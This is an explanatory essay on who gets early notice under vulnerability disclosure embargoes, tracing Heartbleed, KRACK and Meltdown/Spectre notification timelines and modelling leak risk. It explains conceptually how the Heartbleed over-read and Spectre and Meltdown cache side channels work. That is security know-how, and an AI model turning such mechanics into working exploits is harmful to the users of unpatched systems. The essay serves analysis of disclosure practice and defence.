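# Who Is Warned First: Favouritism in Vulnerability Disclosure, from Meltdown and Spectre to AI Defender Programmes

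## What a disclosure embargo is and who is told first

A disclosure embargo is an agreed period of secrecy about a security flaw in software or hardware. Whoever finds the flaw tells a few companies or projects, which keep it secret while they prepare fixes. When the period ends, they publish it, and everyone else learns of the flaw on the same day as any attacker who reads the news. The companies and projects told early have a head start, which is the time between their notice and everyone else's.

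The US Senate examined who gets that head start after Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let attackers read memory they should not have been able to access. Vendors first heard of the flaws in June 2017 and the public on 3 January 2018, according to *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018). The question came up again in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and it gave only selected partners access to the model, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems in vulnerability research.

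CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and vendors handle flaws that affect many parties. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The cause may be a programming mistake, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems. An exploit is software that uses the vulnerability, whether for a harmless demonstration or a break-in. A patch changes installed software to correct the problem. A mitigation blocks or limits an attack without necessarily removing the flaw, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature or putting the machine behind a firewall.

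Publishing a flaw before a patch exists saves attackers the hardest part of their work, which is finding it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), the US standards institute's handbook, says that risk usually rises once a flaw is public, and that the patch may still be days, weeks or months away. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that Bilge and Dumitras, using data from 11 million computers, found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, and that the volume of attacks grew as much as 100,000-fold after disclosure. It also reports that Charrier and Weiner studied 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and exploited before or after disclosure, and put the average time to exploitation at five days.

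An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw either. In the same data, attacks on those 18 flaws had been running for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaws, and during that time the victims had no reason to look for the attacks.

### From discovery to deployment

*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) compares three competing ways of handling a new flaw. In direct disclosure, the finder negotiates privately with the vendor and may tell no one else. In full disclosure, the finder publishes at once, sometimes without warning the vendor. The main argument for doing so was that it frightened vendors who would otherwise have ignored the report. Coordinated disclosure, now the usual practice, is a compromise. The finder reports privately, often with a coordinator's help, but keeps some of the threat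 of full disclosure by giving the vendor a fixed time, commonly 90 days, to release a patch.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases. Suppose a researcher notices that a malformed picture makes an image-reading library run an attacker's code (discovery). The researcher writes to the library's developers, or to a coordinator if they don't answer (reporting). The developers reproduce the fault and decide how urgent it is (validation and prioritisation). They then write and test a patch, and perhaps devise a workaround for people who cannot install it quickly (remediation). The developers and the researcher publish advisories, usually with a CVE, the standard public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability (public awareness). Finally, the people who run the software install the patch (deployment).

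The embargo lasts from when a vulnerability is reported until the public learns of it. Its length varies greatly with its purpose. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, prefer to release a fix as soon as they have one. If the reporter or an affected party asks, they will hold it back for up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives only one valid reason for the delay, the logistics of testing and large rollouts.

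Deployment is slow even when the earlier steps go well. Companies can need over half a year to install a client-software patch on 90% of their machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. The end of an embargo therefore starts a race to patch, and an operator who has already tested and scheduled the patch begins well ahead of one reading the advisory for the first time.

### When many vendors share the flaw

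Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the senators that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was largely a solved problem, but disclosure among many vendors was not. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, call a case large-scale if it involves five or more vendors. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaws in Log4j, a logging component used in many other products, and was fairly sure it had missed some.

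The difficulty depends on how the flaw came to be in so many products, and CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes two arrangements. In a vertical supply chain, the products share one faulty component. The component's developer writes the fix, and every vendor downstream has to add it to its own product and ship it. A fix for a library inside the Android phone system might have to pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone maker, then to the network carrier, before it reaches a phone, and each step lowers the chance that it arrives promptly or at all. In a horizontal supply chain, many vendors have made the same error, often because they followed the same flawed specification. Each must write its own fix. CERT/CC still ranks the 2002 flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has coordinated. Meltdown and Spectre had features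 of both kinds.

When many vendors are fixing the same flaw, one always finishes first. Publishing its patch would expose the customers of vendors still working, but holding it back leaves its own customers unprotected, so the vendors need a shared date. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends that participants accept the earliest end date anyone proposes, then discuss later dates as possible revisions. This is a sensible way to start, but it lets one vendor with a short deadline bring the date forward for all the others, which gives the organisers a motive to tell that vendor late.

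### The three rings of notification

Manion's testimony sets out an order of notification that follows the supply chain. Originating vendors, whose own code or hardware contains the flaw, are told first. They can remove or substantially reduce the flaw, and others can do little until they act. For Meltdown and Spectre, these vendors were the processor makers Intel, AMD and Arm.

The second ring consists of downstream vendors, who build the vulnerable component into their own products. Manion also includes originating vendors whose disclosure policies don't allow a long embargo. A coordinator may reasonably tell these vendors only shortly before publication. In a complicated case, he says, coordinators sometimes don't notify a vendor at all if its policy conflicts with the embargo or they can't trust it to cooperate.

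The third ring consists of parties that don't write the fix but run systems many people depend on. It includes major service providers and those who run the infrastructure that delivers patches, and sometimes critical infrastructure operators and the response teams that serve them. Coordinators rarely need to warn this ring. Doing so makes most sense when an operator can put a mitigation in place before the patch is released, or when the flaw threatens the network that will deliver the patch.

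Membership of the first two rings is mostly a question of fact, since a vendor either ships the faulty component or doesn't. The third ring has no clear boundary, because every hosting company has customers to protect and harm is a matter of degree. In its guidance on secrecy, CERT/CC asks, "By what criteria should you notify service provider X but not service provider Y?" It supplies no criteria, and adds that at some point so many people know so many different things that a leak is certain and the organisers might as well publish.

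### The arithmetic of leaks

The usual argument for a short list is that secrets get out. According to CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks*, leaks are rarely malicious and mostly come from ordinary mistakes, such as copying the wrong person into an email or talking too much at a conference.

The more parties share a secret, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each party has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that a secret shared among $n$ parties holds is then $0.99^n$, which is about 93% for 7 parties, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* does the same calculation with a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 and gets about 99% for 10 parties, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000.

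The same reasoning applies to time. If each party leaks at a constant rate $\lambda$ per month, the chance that $n$ parties keep the secret for $t$ months is $e^{-\lambda n t}$, so only the product of parties and months matters. Twenty parties for six months and 120 parties for one month both make 120 party-months. At an illustrative rate of 1% per party per month, either embargo has about a 30% chance of staying secret. An organiser who can cut the embargo to a sixth of its length can therefore invite six times as many parties with no extra risk of a leak. CERT/CC similarly calls a short embargo the more reliable protection, but cautions that rushed patches cause problems of their own.

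If each party has a 1% chance of leaking, going from 7 parties to 8 lowers the chance of secrecy by less than one percentage point. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak reason to exclude any single vendor with many users, though a good reason not to tell two hundred parties. Because the formula treats every party as equally likely to leak, it can justify limiting how many are told but not the choice of which ones.

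The real rates are unknown, and 1% is probably too high for ordinary cases. Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. At a rate of 1%, 20,000 cases with one notified party each would have produced about 200 leaks. But he could count only the leaks he heard about, and most of the cases drew far less interest than Meltdown and Spectre, which he thought were unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo.

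The model also wrongly assumes that all parties are equally trustworthy. A wider list is more likely to include people who have never handled embargoed information, or whose priorities lead them to tell others early. This is a fair reason to look at a party's record, but it is also a convenient excuse for preferring old friends, because newcomers have no record.

Even if every insider keeps the embargo, open-source developers discuss and fix bugs in public, so an attentive reader can spot a security fix before anyone announces it. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of public bug reports later tied to CVEs. In that study, 98.7% of the reports predated the official disclosure, by a median of 13 days, and 39.9% contained steps for an attack.

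The largest omission is independent rediscovery, where a second person finds the flaw without any leak. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* collects older estimates, which range from about 2% of the flaws in one set of Chrome bugs to 22% a year for Android. AI tools seem to have made rediscovery more common, at least in much-studied code. In the spring of 2026, open-source developers compared experiences in a mailing-list thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (an LLM is a large language model). The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, saw perhaps a third of valid security bugs reported more than once. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*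 (2026) reported a complaint from Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, that such duplicates had made the kernel's private security list difficult to manage. The kernel's documentation now instructs anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public.

Shortening the list doesn't reduce the risk of rediscovery by outsiders. If rediscovery has a monthly rate of $\rho$, the chance that a flaw stays among the insiders for $t$ months is $e^{-(\lambda n + \rho)t}$. Suppose 20 parties share a secret for one month, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking it. If outsiders find 5.7% of such flaws in a year, one of the older estimates, halving the list to 10 cuts the chance of failure from about 2.5% to 1.5%. If they find a third of them within the month (an assumption, since Bagnall gave no time span), the same cut lowers it only from about 34.7% to 34.0%, while the ten excluded parties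 lose their time to prepare.

The people filing duplicates, however, are by definition people who report bugs, and attackers may not be finding the same ones. Lbath and colleagues found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Bagnall also made an opposing argument, that LLMs make it easier to turn a published patch into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same moment. This supports coordination and, equally, a wide embargo list, because a vendor who first hears of the flaw from someone else's patch has less time to respond than before.

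### A test for favouritism

An embargo works by telling some parties before others, so that alone isn't a fault. Favouritism is giving a party early notice or access for reasons such as buying power or personal ties, rather than for its ability to fix the flaw or the harm at stake. Organisers seldom write such reasons down, so it is more useful to ask whether they would have given the same notice to a party with the same ability to fix the flaw and the same users at risk, but no commercial or personal tie to the organisers.

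Suppose a chip maker warns its largest customer, a cloud company, three months before publication. A rival cloud company has as many customers on the same chips and could install the same mitigation, but it buys the chips second-hand. The early notice was justified selection if the chip maker would have warned the rival on the same day. Otherwise it was favouritism, even if the favoured company made excellent use of its three months.

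The comparison has to hold everything else equal, including each vendor's willingness to keep the secret. A coordinator who delays notice to a vendor with a seven-day disclosure policy passes the test if a close partner with the same policy would have waited too. The test is harder to apply to large companies, because the biggest buyers usually also have the most users. A list of very large companies could therefore reflect either favouritism or an effort to protect the most users. Distinguishing the two requires better evidence, such as a smaller firm with an equally essential product that was told late, or criteria that the organisers wrote down before they drew up the list.

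Oversight is a third possibility. CERT/CC says a coordinator is almost certain either to miss some downstream vendor or to keep finished vendors waiting for slower ones, and lists do grow as a case proceeds. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos record that the disclosure of Trojan Source, a way of hiding malicious code from human reviewers, began with 13 vendors and ended with 19. In an oversight, nobody decided to exclude the missing party. The comparison above won't always distinguish this from favouritism, because an organiser who works from a personal address book will overlook strangers but not friends, and a stranger would have been told if they had had a tie to the organiser. The difference is whether the organisers knew that the party existed and shipped the flawed component. If they knew, or if someone told them during the embargo and they still kept the party waiting, they can no longer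 call it an oversight and have to give a reason.

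## Heartbleed and KRACK: unequal notice before 2018

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message and stating its length. The second computer then sends the same message back. OpenSSL's code never compared the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back the message plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private encryption keys. Adding a single length check fixed the flaw. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100.

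### Who knew before 7 April 2014

OpenSSL published the flaw on 7 April 2014. The table combines Durumeric and colleagues' timeline, press reports, and a Debian developer's timeline, which Danen (2014) corrected for Red Hat in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*. NCSC-FI is Finland's national cyber security centre. CloudFlare and Akamai carry web traffic for other companies' sites.

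| Who | When they learned | Through whom | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | By 21 March | Its own engineer, Neel Mehta | 17 days |
| CloudFlare | By 31 March | Probably Google | 7 days |
| OpenSSL | 1 April | Google | 6 days |
| Codenomicon, a Finnish testing firm | 2 or 3 April | Its own discovery | 4 or 5 days |
| NCSC-FI | 3 April | Codenomicon | 4 days |
| Akamai | By 4 April | Someone in the "OpenSSL community" | 3 days |
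| Facebook | Before publication | Unknown | Unknown |
| Red Hat and other distributions | Morning of 7 April | OpenSSL, then Red Hat | About 11 hours |
| Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco, Juniper | At publication | The public announcement | None |

Google has never published a list of the companies it warned about Heartbleed, or its reasons for choosing them. Mark Cox of OpenSSL recalled that when Google reported the flaw on 1 April, it said it had already "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo", according to *google selfish over heartbleed security bug disclosure*, a Fairfax Media investigation published in the Illawarra Mercury. Cox did not have the providers' names, and Google declined to give them.

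CloudFlare was almost certainly one of them. In the company's announcement, *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, Sullivan thanked only unnamed "partners". CloudFlare's chief executive told eWEEK that the news had come from researchers involved in finding the bug. Danen's Red Hat colleague Seifried (2014), writing in the same mailing-list thread, took this to mean the Finns. But Eronen (2014), of NCSC-FI, replied that Codenomicon had told only NCSC-FI, which had told only OpenSSL. The dates also rule out the Finns, because CloudFlare patched its servers on 31 March and Codenomicon found the flaw in April. OpenSSL didn't know on 31 March either. Unless there was another, unrecorded discoverer, the warning must have started at Google.

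How the warning spread is less certain. According to *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret*, a Verge article available in an unofficial copy at thevergetoday.pages.dev, a friend wrote to a CloudFlare security engineer asking for the engineer's encryption key, then explained the flaw once the two had a secure channel and a non-disclosure agreement. Facebook received a similar message. People close to Silicon Valley security circles told Fairfax that engineers at both companies talked regularly with Google's, which fits this account. Akamai first said the OpenSSL team had warned it, but after the team denied this, Akamai said the warning came from someone in the wider OpenSSL community.

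Personal ties didn't always bring early notice. Cox worked for both Red Hat and OpenSSL and could have warned Red Hat on 1 April, but Seifried wrote that Cox kept the two jobs strictly apart. Red Hat opened its own record of the bug on the morning of 7 April. Fourteen minutes later it wrote to the distros list, a private mailing list for security staff at Linux distributions and the BSD family of operating systems.

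That message only offered to send details on request. Durumeric and colleagues count Debian and SUSE among the distributions that had notice, but Perez (2014), of Debian, gave a different account in the thread. He said that Debian had failed to answer in time, which he considered its own fault, and that Ubuntu had apparently failed to answer too. SUSE had asked for the details and apparently got no reply. A Red Hat engineer said he had answered most of those who wrote. Whoever is right, several large distributions had nothing ready that evening. Reed Loden, also in the thread, had heard from someone at Ubuntu that its fixed packages would take until the next day at the earliest, and Perez replied that Debian and SUSE hadn't been aware of the flaw either.

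OpenSSL and Red Hat had planned to publish on 9 April. On the afternoon of the 7th, NCSC-FI reported Codenomicon's discovery to OpenSSL, which published about two hours later. As Seifried understood it, a second independent discovery made it likely that attackers had the flaw too. Eronen thought OpenSSL should have kept the secret longer so that more sites could patch, though he accepted that telling more people would have made a leak more likely.

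The usual order of notification was therefore reversed. CloudFlare, which only ran the faulty code, heard about the bug before OpenSSL, which had written it, and Akamai heard before any distribution. The formal channels gave almost no notice. NCSC-FI spent four days reproducing the bug and preparing to warn vendors, but ran out of time before warning any. OpenSSL had known for almost six days when the distros list received its first message. Perez asked why coordination couldn't have started when Google first reported the flaw, and nobody in the thread had an answer.

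### Connections or merit?

The delay mattered most in the first two days. Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks before Heartbleed became public in the traffic records they examined, but potential attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours of disclosure. At about that time, another researcher's scan found that Yahoo, then the fourth most popular site on the internet, was still vulnerable. After two days, so were 11% of encrypted sites in the top million. Durumeric and colleagues attribute part of the slow recovery to the failure to warn major operating system vendors. The excluded companies weren't all equally exposed, however. The paper lists Twitter's site as never having been vulnerable.

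Much of the criticism in the press concerned Google's 17-day head start. Patrick Gray, an Australian security analyst, thought it reasonable for Google to fix its servers before telling anyone, and called 11 days quick for a bug that had existed for two years. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, pointed out that Google might have had a million servers to patch. Both points are fair, since whoever finds a flaw knows about it first, but they don't explain why CloudFlare heard before OpenSSL, or why it got advance notice and Yahoo didn't.

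Gray defended that choice on grounds of trust. He said groups that receive advance notice "always leak like sieves", so people should warn only those they know personally and are sure of. Willy Susilo, a computer science professor, described the same practice as leaking to "their friends basically". Ted Unangst, an OpenBSD developer, framed the question on his blog, flak, as whether notice depended on "who needed to know or who you needed to know".

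CloudFlare had a good claim to early notice, because one patch on its servers protected every customer who used it for encryption. But Akamai did the same kind of work and heard up to four days later, apparently from someone other than Google. Amazon's cloud service also had many customers to protect, and it got no early notice. This was favouritism, by the test of whether a stranger with the same users at risk would have had the same notice. That judgement is provisional because Google's reasons are unknown, but Google can't have left out companies as prominent as Yahoo and Amazon by oversight.

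Engineers seem to have warned other engineers they knew, and commercial rivalry explains less than the coverage suggested. Fairfax stressed that Google had withheld the flaw from rivals such as Yahoo, but somebody warned Facebook, which also competed with Google for advertising. This is hard on the companies left out. Nobody had accused Yahoo of being careless with secrets, and the only thing it could have done differently was hire people with better connections.

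The distributions were treated more fairly on 7 April. Everyone on the list received the same message, and those that missed out did so because of a short deadline, slow replies or an overloaded inbox.

### OpenBSD and the list it declined to join

OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its attention to security, had the opposite problem from Yahoo: it was well known in the field, but some people didn't trust it with a secret. In May 2014, after Heartbleed, Seifried asked Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, whether he or a deputy should join the distros list. De Raadt refused, writing that his developers were unpaid, that he had no time for another mailing list, and that "our processes are simply commit & publish". Weber (2014), in *CVE Request*, reminded the other subscribers of this a month later.

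Weber brought it up because OpenSSL had just announced another set of flaws. This time it had notified the list on 2 June, three days before the announcement, and given details to each distribution that asked. A message archived by Openwall (2014) called the arrangement "just right". But de Raadt (2014), in *new OpenSSL flaws*, complained that OpenBSD had received no warning, although most of the flaws were also in LibreSSL, the library it had split off from OpenSSL after Heartbleed. LWN, a Linux news site, reported much dispute over who was at fault.

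Both sides had a case. OpenBSD had turned down the channel through which everyone else heard, so a hidden motive isn't needed to explain why it was left out that week. But when de Raadt declined to join a mailing list, he didn't decline to hear about holes in his own software, and OpenSSL could have emailed him separately.

The security company Qualys did that three years later. In May 2017 it was coordinating disclosure of Stack Clash, a group of memory flaws in Unix-like systems, and Qualys (2017) explained that it had contacted OpenBSD separately because OpenBSD wasn't on the list. OpenBSD released a fix on 18 May, one day after the list's members were told. The embargo was due to end on 30 May, but Red Hat then had it extended to 19 June, according to *Embargoes handling* from isopenbsdsecu.re, a critical review of OpenBSD. Nobody has published the terms Qualys set.

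Some people were unhappy, but those involved kept the details under embargo because the underlying weakness was already public. In a second, less famous case from the same embargo, somebody posted related patches to public Linux kernel lists on 2 June, according to a message archived by Openwall (2017). Qualys's findings, which Red Hat engineers knew about internally, may have inspired the patches.

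### What Vanhoef and OpenBSD agreed

KRACK, short for key reinstallation attacks, was a set of flaws in WPA2, the protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. When a device joins a network, the two exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key, which the device should install only once. An attacker within radio range can cause the third message to be received again. The device then reinstalls the key and resets the counter that makes each packet's encryption different, and the attacker can use the resulting repetition to decrypt traffic. The error was in the Wi-Fi standard, so even products that followed it correctly were vulnerable.

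Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered KRACK, told OpenBSD about it on 15 July 2017, at about the same time as the other vendors whose products he had tested. He included a suggested patch and proposed to publish around the end of August. De Raadt objected that having to hold back a finished fix for a month discouraged volunteers. As a compromise, Vanhoef allowed OpenBSD to release the patch without saying what it was for.

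Vendors' replies then convinced Vanhoef that the flaw was in the protocol itself, and he brought in CERT/CC. On 28 August CERT/CC notified a much wider group, which included Arch Linux, Aruba and Asus, according to its public note on KRACK. Publication moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before the public learned of the flaw.

Vanhoef later said that allowing the silent patch was a bad decision, because someone could have rediscovered the flaw by studying the patch. He said OpenBSD would learn of future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

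The OpenBSD developer Stefan Sperling, quoted on isopenbsdsecu.re, recalled that OpenBSD had accepted a six-week embargo while complaining that it was far too long. When Vanhoef extended it, the project "decided to stick to the original agreement", and Vanhoef gave "an agreeing nod". Sperling also objected to the extension because CERT/CC's involvement meant that US government agencies would know, and OpenBSD had no idea who the other insiders were. He argued that keeping the fix secret would have left OpenBSD's users exposed to all of them.

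The two accounts agree that Vanhoef consented, so OpenBSD didn't break the embargo. They differ over whether he had granted a favour or confirmed a date. The dates support OpenBSD's account. Fichtner (2017), a developer of the firewall system OPNsense, observed in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* that 30 August was the "end of August" deadline, which left little to compromise on. Under the original plan, the patch would have preceded publication by only a day or so, but the extension gave anyone curious nearly seven weeks to work out why OpenBSD had changed its Wi-Fi code, while most other vendors had only just started on their fixes.

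### A penalty or a precaution

Nothing in the first round of KRACK notices suggests favouritism. Vanhoef first told the vendors whose products he had tested, including OpenBSD, and told the rest once he understood how widespread the problem was. His decision to tell OpenBSD later in future is harder to judge. How the project handles secrets is a legitimate consideration, but the decision avoids favouritism only if a large company that insisted on the original date would also be told later. The same standard applies to anyone who holds Stack Clash against OpenBSD. If patching in public during an embargo is a reason for late notice, and Red Hat's inside knowledge did lead to the kernel patches of 2 June, then Red Hat should have had late notice too.

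Late notice is a precaution when the delay is based on the risk. If Vanhoef had told OpenBSD about KRACK in early October, its developers would still have had time to apply the small patch he had already drafted, and nobody would have had seven weeks to study it before disclosure. This would also have addressed de Raadt's complaint about sitting on finished work, but not Sperling's. Insiders can attack OpenBSD's users during an embargo whether or not OpenBSD knows about the flaw, and late notice only takes away the project's chance to do something about it.

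The same delay penalises a project when the fix takes longer than the notice allows. A week is enough to add one check to Wi-Fi code, but it is nearly useless for a flaw that forces developers to redesign part of an operating system. Meltdown did that a few months later, and OpenBSD had no advance notice of it. A coordinator acting out of caution would estimate how long the fix will take and give at least that much time, or offer the project earlier notice in return for an explicit promise to wait.

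Vendors with incompatible policies and vendors who can't be trusted call for different treatment, though Manion, who pointed to KRACK in his testimony, mentioned both in the same sentence. A coordinator can plan around a project that announces it will publish quickly, but not around one that promises secrecy and then leaks. OpenBSD is the first kind. Even isopenbsdsecu.re, which accuses it of "not playing well" with embargoes, says it never technically broke one. Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer and a sharp critic of de Raadt, conceded the same in 2018, though he maintained that de Raadt had no interest in working with other vendors.

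Embargoes are in one respect harder on open-source projects, however they behave. Google, CloudFlare and Akamai all protected their own users before Heartbleed was public, and Seifried called Google's decision "completely understandable". OpenBSD did the same for its users with KRACK. But anyone can read OpenBSD's patch, while outsiders can't inspect one on CloudFlare's servers. OpenBSD's patch does create extra risk for everyone else, because OpenBSD delivers fixes by publishing source code.

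Telling the objectors last also affects how long embargoes run. OpenBSD complained in July that six weeks was too long, and the KRACK embargo eventually lasted three months. If OpenBSD learns of a vulnerability only in the final week, it can't object to the embargo's length until the date is already settled.

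## Meltdown and Spectre: the order in which companies were told

Meltdown and Spectre exploit techniques that chip makers have used since the 1990s to make processors faster, so they were much harder to fix than Heartbleed and KRACK, which needed only small patches. Chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies each had to do part of the repair, so somebody had to decide which of them to tell first.

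### How the attacks work

A processor typically needs over 100 clock cycles to fetch a value from main memory. Instead of waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and starts doing it, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. But it doesn't undo changes to its cache, a small, fast store of recently used memory.

An attacker can use the cache as a side channel, inferring a secret from a trace such as timing instead of reading it directly. Horn (2018), a researcher at Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, gave an example that steals one bit at a time. The attacker makes the processor speculatively read a forbidden byte, then load data from one of two harmless memory locations, depending on whether a chosen bit of that byte is 0 or 1. The processor soon cancels both steps, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker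 then times a read of each location, and the faster read reveals the bit. Horn used this method on an Intel Xeon processor to read the Linux kernel's protected memory at about 2,000 bytes per second.

Meltdown and Spectre differ in how the attacker reads the forbidden byte. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory, marked as off limits, in every program's memory map. Most Intel processors and some Arm designs would speculatively read the off-limits data anyway, and Meltdown exploits this. Communications of the ACM's *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* (2018) reported that AMD's processors were apparently immune.

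Spectre affects all three makers' chips and makes the victim's own code read the memory. Horn described two forms. In the first, the attacker sends a program valid requests until the processor predicts that the next one will be valid, then sends one that reaches outside the permitted range. In the second, the attacker trains the processor's predictions so that the victim's code speculatively jumps to the wrong instructions. Horn used the second form inside a virtual machine to read the memory of the computer hosting it, at about 1,500 bytes per second. Cloud companies rely on the boundary between virtual machines and their host to isolate their customers from one another.

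Operating system developers could block Meltdown on their own by taking the kernel out of each program's memory map. Fixing the second form of Spectre needed more cooperation. One remedy combined new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor, with operating system changes that used it. Another was retpoline, devised by Paul Turner at Google, which compiles software in a way that keeps the processor from speculating at the risky jumps. Browser makers also had to act, because a malicious web page could run an attack. Mozilla made Firefox's timers less precise to make it harder for a page to measure the cache.

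Cloud customers couldn't fully protect themselves, however quickly they patched. Ubuntu's *Information leak via speculative execution side channel attacks* warned that the distribution's fixes were complete only if the underlying microcode, firmware and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) were also up to date. In a cloud, the provider controls all three. Fortune (2018) described Amazon and Google rushing to patch their data centres while Microsoft and Apple worked on their operating systems.

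### The insiders, month by month

Project Zero told the three chip makers and left it to them to tell anyone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. Matt Linton, of Google's incident response team, later said on a conference panel that the chip makers "owned the embargo" (TechTarget, *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, 2018).

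The table follows the fullest chronology, *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), except where somebody closer to the event gave a firmer date. Thomas Gleixner maintains the Linux kernel's code for x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. The firmer dates come from Horn, *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018) for Arm, Linton for Google, and Ubuntu's own log for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. The table counts each head start up to publication on 3 January 2018.

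| When in 2017 | Who learned | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Intel, AMD and Arm | 216 days |
| By 11 June | Arm's architecture partners, which design their own processors to Arm's specification | At least 206 days |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | About 171 days |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others | 4 to 5 months |
| September (disputed for Red Hat) | Red Hat, SUSE and other vendors | 3 to 4 months |
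| Late October | The kernel's x86 maintainers, about part of Meltdown | About 10 weeks |
| 9 November | Canonical | 55 days |
| 21 December | The kernel's x86 maintainers, about Spectre | 13 days |

Gleixner's slides and a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, covered by eWeek (2018), both date the first reports to July, but neither man was an insider that summer. Horn and Kim both give 1 June, and Intel (2018) also gives June in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, so Gleixner and Kroah-Hartman almost certainly misremembered the date.

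Google was warned late by accident. Project Zero treats Google, its parent company, like any other vendor and expected Intel to warn it, while the chip makers assumed that Google already knew, as SC Media (2018) reported. The mix-up delayed the warning to one of the chip makers' biggest customers by 45 days, so buying power can't fully explain the order in which companies were told.

The August date for Microsoft and Apple is easier to confirm. AppleInsider reported that Intel told other technology companies by Project Zero's original 90-day deadline of 30 August. It's less clear whether chip makers other than Intel passed on the warning. SC Media's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal* (2018) says that the chip makers informed Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, but according to Tom's Hardware, AMD told nobody.

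Red Hat's date is the hardest to settle. Gleixner says September, but Christopher Robinson, who led Red Hat's product security team, said on the panel that the team wasn't "officially" informed until the end of November. Both could be right, since a few Red Hat engineers may have signed confidentiality agreements in September and Robinson's team may have found out later. Insiders often needed permission to tell their own colleagues, and one team at Google had known for weeks before another. But Gleixner wasn't an insider in September either, so the earlier date is second-hand.

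There are no published dates for when other insiders were told. Intel wrote in its letter that it told certain computer makers and cloud providers once the mitigations were sufficiently developed. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo was one of the companies told, and Senator John Thune said Huawei was another, according to MeriTalk. Microsoft warned several antivirus makers so that their products would keep working after the update, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*.

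The most striking gap was between Microsoft, which had been told under embargo by August, and the Linux kernel's x86 maintainers, who heard about Spectre on 21 December. Both write operating system code for the same processors. Kroah-Hartman said that some kernel developers heard rumours on 25 October, and only because "another very large operating system vendor" had told Intel to inform them. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, was also trying to get the maintainers included at about that time.

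By October, other insiders had pointed out that the Linux maintainers hadn't been told, yet Intel kept Spectre from them for another eight weeks, so it can't have been an oversight. Intel could reply that it had already covered Linux by telling Red Hat and SUSE, which might excuse its silence until October. Gleixner's entry for August includes the line "Don't worry about Linux, we are taking care of that", presumably Intel's answer to other vendors who asked. Kroah-Hartman's explanation was that Intel was used to working with companies. Unless Intel had a better reason than that, the delay was favouritism.

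### From 90 days to 222

Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days. According to AMD's letter to Congress, as reported by Silicon Republic and AppleInsider, Google extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January. Intel's letter says that Google did so after consulting the companies working on mitigations. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) quotes the reason given, the "complex nature of the vulnerability and mitigations". Ubuntu's log records 9 January as the agreed date from 20 November. In *Ubuntu Updates for the Meltdown / Spectre Vulnerabilities*, Kirkland (2018), of Canonical, wrote that "essentially every operating system, hardware, and cloud vendor in the world" had agreed to it, although many vendors had not been told about the vulnerabilities.

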